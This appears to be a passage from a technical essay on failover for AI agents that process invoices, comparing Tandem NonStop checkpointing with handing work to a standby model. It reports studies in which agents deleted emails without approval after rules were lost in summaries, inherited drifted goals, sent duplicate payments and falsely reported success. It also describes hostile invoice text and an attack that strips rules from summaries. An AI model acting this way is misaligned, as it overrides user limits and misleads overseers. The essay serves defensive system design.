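The company could reduce the workload by settling disputes over small invoices by majority vote. If four-fifths of the 412 disputed invoices were for less than 500 dollars, people would review only about 82. The vote would let through up to 150 more wrong decisions on small invoices, and a fraudster could split a large bill to stay below the limit. The payment software should therefore add up each supplier's recent invoices before it applies the limit.

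The company also has to decide what happens when reviewers can't keep up. If the software automatically paid invoices that had waited too long, a fraudster could fill the queue with hundreds of confusing bills and wait for the deadline to pass. Keeping the payments on hold would follow HP's rule for an unexplained mismatch, but the company would pay some honest suppliers late.

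## Handing work to a standby model

When a model that processes a company's invoices crashes, or the company stops it because of a suspected fault, another model has to finish the work. A NonStop backup did this by continuing from the primary's last checkpoint. A standby AI model can take over in much the same way, but it may inherit the first model's mistakes or send a payment twice.

### What starts a takeover

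According to Gray, a system can detect a failure either when the failed part reports it or when the part's regular "I'm Alive" messages stop. Tandem's fail-fast programs checked their inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stopped at the first error they found. If a NonStop system program found an error it could not recover from, it halted its whole processor, and the backups took over.

The invoice company can use similar triggers, switching to the standby when the model's server crashes or stops answering, or when a payment record fails a simple check, such as whether it has an account number. These triggers do not detect a well-written decision to pay a forged invoice.

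A standby therefore needs a separate detector of wrong answers, such as a comparison with a second working model. The company could also mix 100 invoices with known correct decisions into each day's work. A model with a 2 percent error rate would get about two of them wrong, so 15 errors would be a good reason to switch to the standby. These test invoices would reveal a lasting fault, such as damaged weights, but would not catch an isolated wrong decision on a real invoice.

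### Bugs that vanish and bugs that return

Takeover after a detected failure helps only if the standby doesn't fail in the same way. A NonStop backup ran the same program as the primary, so a bug that stopped the primary could also stop the backup.

Gray argued that most bugs in mature software would not recur when a backup retried the work. He distinguished "Bohrbugs", which are as solid as Niels Bohr's model of the atom and recur on every retry, from "Heisenbugs", which are named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and vanish when someone looks for them. Testing removes most Bohrbugs because engineers can easily reproduce them. The remaining bugs tend to need rare conditions, such as full storage or two events in an unlucky order, and those conditions have often passed by the time a backup tries again.

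Gray guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code contained several thousand bugs, but these bugs caused few system failures. His only direct evidence on whether retrying works came from the spooler, a program that manages documents waiting to be printed. When one spooler process detected a fault and stopped, another retried the operation. In the error logs of several dozen systems, only 1 of 132 software faults also stopped the second process.

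That is one count from one program, and Gray presented the general claim as a conjecture. He cites a study of IBM's MVS operating system that found a lower success rate with a different method. MVS's recovery routines kept the system running after 76 percent of the software faults they handled.

### How often Tandem's backups survived

Lee and Iyer (1995) examined the question with much better data in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*. They collected 200 reports, from four months of 1991, of processor halts that seemed to come from faults in GUARDIAN, the NonStop operating system. Tandem's analysts had found a software fault in 153 cases, and in another 26 they suspected one. The remaining 21 were mostly hardware faults or operators' mistakes.

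The 179 software reports described 174 failures, because some failures were reported twice. Lee and Iyer excluded five that were special cases or that they could not classify. In 138 of the remaining 169, or 82 percent, only one processor halted, which a NonStop system was designed to survive. The table shows why these failures did not spread.

| Why only one processor halted | Share of the 138 halts |
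|---|---|
| The backup repeated the task without triggering the fault | 29% |
| The backup did not have to repeat the task | 20% |
| The fault stopped a processor that was running a backup process | 16% |
| Analysts had not found the fault | 19% |
| Other reasons, or too little information | 16% |

A backup that repeated a task successfully usually did so because its processor was in a different state. In one case, a primary requested a block of memory when its busy processor had none free. A bug made the request appear to have succeeded, so the primary used an invalid address and its processor halted. The backup probably made the same request on its own processor, which had memory available.

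In other cases the backup never ran the operation that had crashed the primary. For example, if an operator's command to add a terminal crashed the primary, the system did not automatically send the command to the backup. Other programs on the halted processor could continue, but the command was lost. Without these 28 cases, the survival rate falls to 78 percent (110 of 141).

Another 22 halts, the 16 percent in the table, were failures of backup processes. Lee and Iyer saw these as a drawback of the design, because the extra code for process pairs introduced its own bugs. Excluding them as well gives 74 percent (88 of 119), which Lee and Iyer round to about 75 percent. In *Software fault tolerance in computer operating systems* (1994), Iyer and Lee had reported about 70 percent and given the same main explanation, that the backup ran under different conditions.

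In the other 31 failures, more than one processor halted. Lee and Iyer could explain why the backup failed in 21 of them. In 17, the same fault stopped both the primary and the backup, and in four, a different fault struck during the takeover. A third process might not have helped in the 17 cases, because the same fault could have stopped it too.

Backups repeated the task safely in 40 cases and failed from the same fault in 17, so about 30 percent of these faults recurred (17 of 57). Although the comparison is rough, that is far more than the 1 in 132 in Gray's count. The true rate was probably lower. Experienced Tandem engineers believed that customers left about 80 percent of software failures unreported and that most of those had stopped only one processor. If they were right, the overall survival rate may have been as high as 96 percent.

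A system that survived a software fault still contained it. Of the 153 reports with a known software cause, 72 percent concerned a fault that someone had already reported. Customers who had not yet had trouble with a fault often hesitated to install the fix because they feared it would cause new problems.

The study covers only failures in which the operating system detected an error and halted a processor. It would not include a program that calculated a wrong balance and kept running. The 75 percent therefore measures how well backups recovered after the system detected an error. An operator can't use it to estimate how many wrong results would be detected.

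### Trying again with a different sample, context or model

Tandem's backups often survived because they ran under different conditions. An operator of AI models can change the conditions by drawing a new random sample, starting with a fresh context or switching models.

Sampling a model again can remove a chance error, much as a retry avoids a Heisenbug. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied recur in every sample, so they are closer to Bohrbugs. Gray expected testing to leave mainly bugs that vanish on retry, but self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models. Retrying may therefore be less useful for models than it was for Tandem's software.

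Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy detects errors. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that changed between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

A fresh context helps when mistakes already in the text lead a model to make new ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In its tests on long tasks made of simple steps, models did significantly better when they could see only the most recent turns. Telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. But a model that sees only recent turns can't do work that depends on much earlier ones. Hiding earlier turns may also be unnecessary for some models. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning disappears when a model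 reasons before it answers.

Changing models mid-task has mixed results. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, interrupted coding agents working on 500 real software problems and had another model finish. They used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two developers. The new model always received the edited files but only sometimes received the transcript, the full record of the first model's text, actions and results. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

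| Handover | Weaker model alone | Full transcript | Files without transcript | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 | 85.8 |

(The models' scores alone differ between rows because each row covers only problems that lasted long enough for a handover.)

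Seeing the first model's transcript helped weak models that took over from strong ones, but hurt strong models that took over from weak ones. Even without the transcript, the strong models solved fewer problems than they did alone, perhaps because the weak model's edits were still in the files. For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's transcript and edits and starting again with Opus would have solved 79.2 percent of problems at an average cost of $0.90 per problem, including the wasted work. Continuing from the full transcript solved 69.2 percent and cost $1.61.

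The result of a handover depends on what the transcript contains. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from Luna on web research questions, where much of the transcript was evidence from searches, it recovered almost 96 percent of the difference between the two models.

### What the standby receives

Gray compared several ways for a primary to keep its backup informed. Apart from lock-step, each has a rough equivalent for AI agents.

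| Gray's design | What a standby agent would receive | What it would lose | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State checkpointing | The full transcript | Almost nothing | The first model's wrong conclusions and any hostile text it processed |
| Automatic checkpointing | The saved incoming messages, to work through again | The first model's reasoning | Hostile text and wrong data in those messages |
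| Delta checkpointing | A summary of what changed | Details, and often rules | Wrong conclusions presented as facts |
| Persistence | Only the original task | All progress that is not in a file or database | Hostile text in the task, and errors already saved |

#### The full transcript

In state checkpointing, the primary sends its state changes to its backup before each major event. Gray considered this very reliable but hard to program. It is easy with a language model because the transcript is text, but the standby may accept the first model's conclusions without checking them.

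In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model answer all but the last of a series of questions about a passage, then had another model answer the last one. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5-nano's answers than after its own, although it still had the passage. The researchers suggest that models sometimes stay consistent with inherited answers instead of checking the passage. In a test of following instructions, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, and the largest gain came when a weak model continued a stronger one's conversation.

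A standby model can also inherit a wrong goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximize profit, while messages during the run urged them to reduce emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the profit goal when they worked alone, but drifted from it when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift. All these models are now old, and each test had only ten runs, so a company should test its own primary and standby models together.

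At the invoice company, the first model might write something like "I have verified the bank details" in its transcript. If that model was wrong, the standby may repeat the error without checking the supplier's record. The transcript would also contain any instruction a fraudster had hidden in the invoice.

#### Replayed messages

In automatic checkpointing, the operating system saves a process's messages and replays them to the backup, which repeats the work to reach the same state. Gray thought this would require sending too much data. With this method, a standby agent would receive the task, the documents and the saved results of lookups, and would do its own reasoning.

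This removes the first model's conclusions but not any error the two models share. If the standby requests a lookup that the first model never made, the software has to run it live. For a payment that has already gone out, the software must return the saved result and never send the payment again.

#### A summary of changes

In delta checkpointing, the primary sends the backup a description of each change instead of the raw data. At Tandem this halved the number of messages and cut their total size to a third. Gray added that it also made a bug in the primary less likely to corrupt the backup's state.

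An AI agent's summary is less dependable, because a model decides what to include. Agents already summarize their own work when the text outgrows their context window, which is called compaction, and several studies show that the summaries often omit the user's rules.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but delete none without approval. The agent followed this rule in all 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the rule was missing from the summary. Across the study's main tests, the summarizing methods kept an average of 17 percent of such rules.

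The figure was much higher in real coding sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and found that summaries kept 81 percent of them. But the summaries lost 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6 percent of those about what to build. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the agents were prompted to include constraints. The losses accumulated because the agents wrote each new summary from the last one.

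An attacker can exploit this weakness. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes hostile text that leads a model to omit a legitimate rule from its summary. The standby would then receive a summary that lacks the rule but contains nothing suspicious.

The company can avoid much of this by storing its rules separately and attaching the original wording to every handover. Wang and colleagues' version of this method kept more than 90 percent of the rules. But an agent may still break a rule that stays in its text. When the researchers repeated the approval rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, which is another reason to enforce the most important limits in the payment software.

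Notes are still useful for long tasks. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and gave its successors either the files alone or the files with some record of the earlier work. With a record, the median number of steps to finish fell by 20 to 59 percent, because successors spent less effort rediscovering what the first agent had done. The share of problems solved rose by 1 to 15 percentage points.

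One kind of note had fixed fields, such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty. KC and Budathoki prompted successors to treat any record as evidence to verify. That seems sensible, but they did not test handovers without this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

#### Only the original task

A persistent process pair is the simplest of Gray's designs. The backup starts with no record of the work in progress, a condition he called amnesia. A standby agent would likewise start with a fresh context and the original task.

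Starting the task over suits invoices, which take little time to process again. It is also the safest choice when the company has stopped the first model over a suspected wrong answer, since the transcript may contain the mistake. After a simple crash in the middle of a long research task, the company might accept the risk of passing on notes to save hours of work.

The fresh start doesn't undo what the first model has already saved, such as a wrong account number in the supplier's file. Gray warned that persistent pairs used alone could likewise leave a database "in a mess", and proposed combining them with transactions.

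### Handing over one invoice

A transaction is a group of operations that take effect completely or not at all. If a primary fails partway through one, the system undoes the partial changes and the backup starts again from the original request. The backup can do this without any record of the primary's progress.

A database can't undo a payment that has reached the bank, so the company also needs a way to recognize repeated requests. NonStop numbered the messages in a conversation sequentially. If a request arrived twice, the receiver recognized the number and sent its earlier reply again. Many payment services now accept a similar request number, usually called an idempotency key, and carry out each numbered request only once.

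Suppose the working model decides to pay invoice 4417, for 1,200 dollars, and its machine crashes during the payment. The handover could go as follows:

1. Before contacting the bank, the payment software stores the approved record in the database, with the request number 4417-1 and the status "sending". It does this in one transaction.
2. The software sends the payment and its number to the bank. The machine crashes before a reply arrives, so nobody knows whether the bank has paid.
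3. The standby starts on another machine with the original invoice and the company's rules. The database undoes any unfinished transaction, such as a half-written change to the supplier's file, but keeps the "sending" entry because that transaction was complete.
4. The software on the new machine finds the entry. It doesn't ask the standby for a new payment record, and instead sends the stored one again with the same number.
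5. If the bank has already paid, it returns the original result. If the first request never arrived, the bank pays now. If the first request was only delayed, it has no effect when it finally arrives.
6. The software changes the status to "paid", and the standby continues with any remaining work, such as a message to the supplier.

If the crash had happened before step 1, there would be no entry, and the standby would decide the invoice from the beginning.

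A standby that asks the bank whether the payment exists, and sends a new one if it doesn't, can still cause a duplicate. The bank may correctly answer that it has no payment, and then receive the original, delayed request after the standby has sent another. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that no such checking method can always prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed.

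Li also tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and similar work. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the best models almost always checked before retrying, and they repeated the action in 0.5 percent of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56 percent of cases. Waiting helped. With delays of up to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour before checking avoided duplicates in 84 percent of cases, but it took about 50 minutes on average.

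Request numbers worked better, reducing duplicates from 28 to 4 percent of cases when every service accepted them. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left out or changed the number. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original number caused a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new number for the retry, and both retries caused duplicates. The payment software, not the model, should therefore create the number and keep it for every attempt.

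The company shouldn't rely on the agent to report a double payment either. In 90 percent of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Automatic retries in ordinary client software can make the problem worse, because they repeat a request before the model can check. In Li's tests, the share of cases in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent with these retries.

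A request number prevents a second payment, but the first may still be wrong. The standby can review invoice 4417 after the handover, and if it decides the company should have held the payment, a person can ask the bank to stop or recover the money. The number can also expose some disagreements. Li's simulated billing service, which followed the rules of the payment company Stripe, rejected a repeated number if the details had changed. If faulty software sent the standby's own record under the number 4417-1 with a different account, a bank with the same rule would refuse the request.
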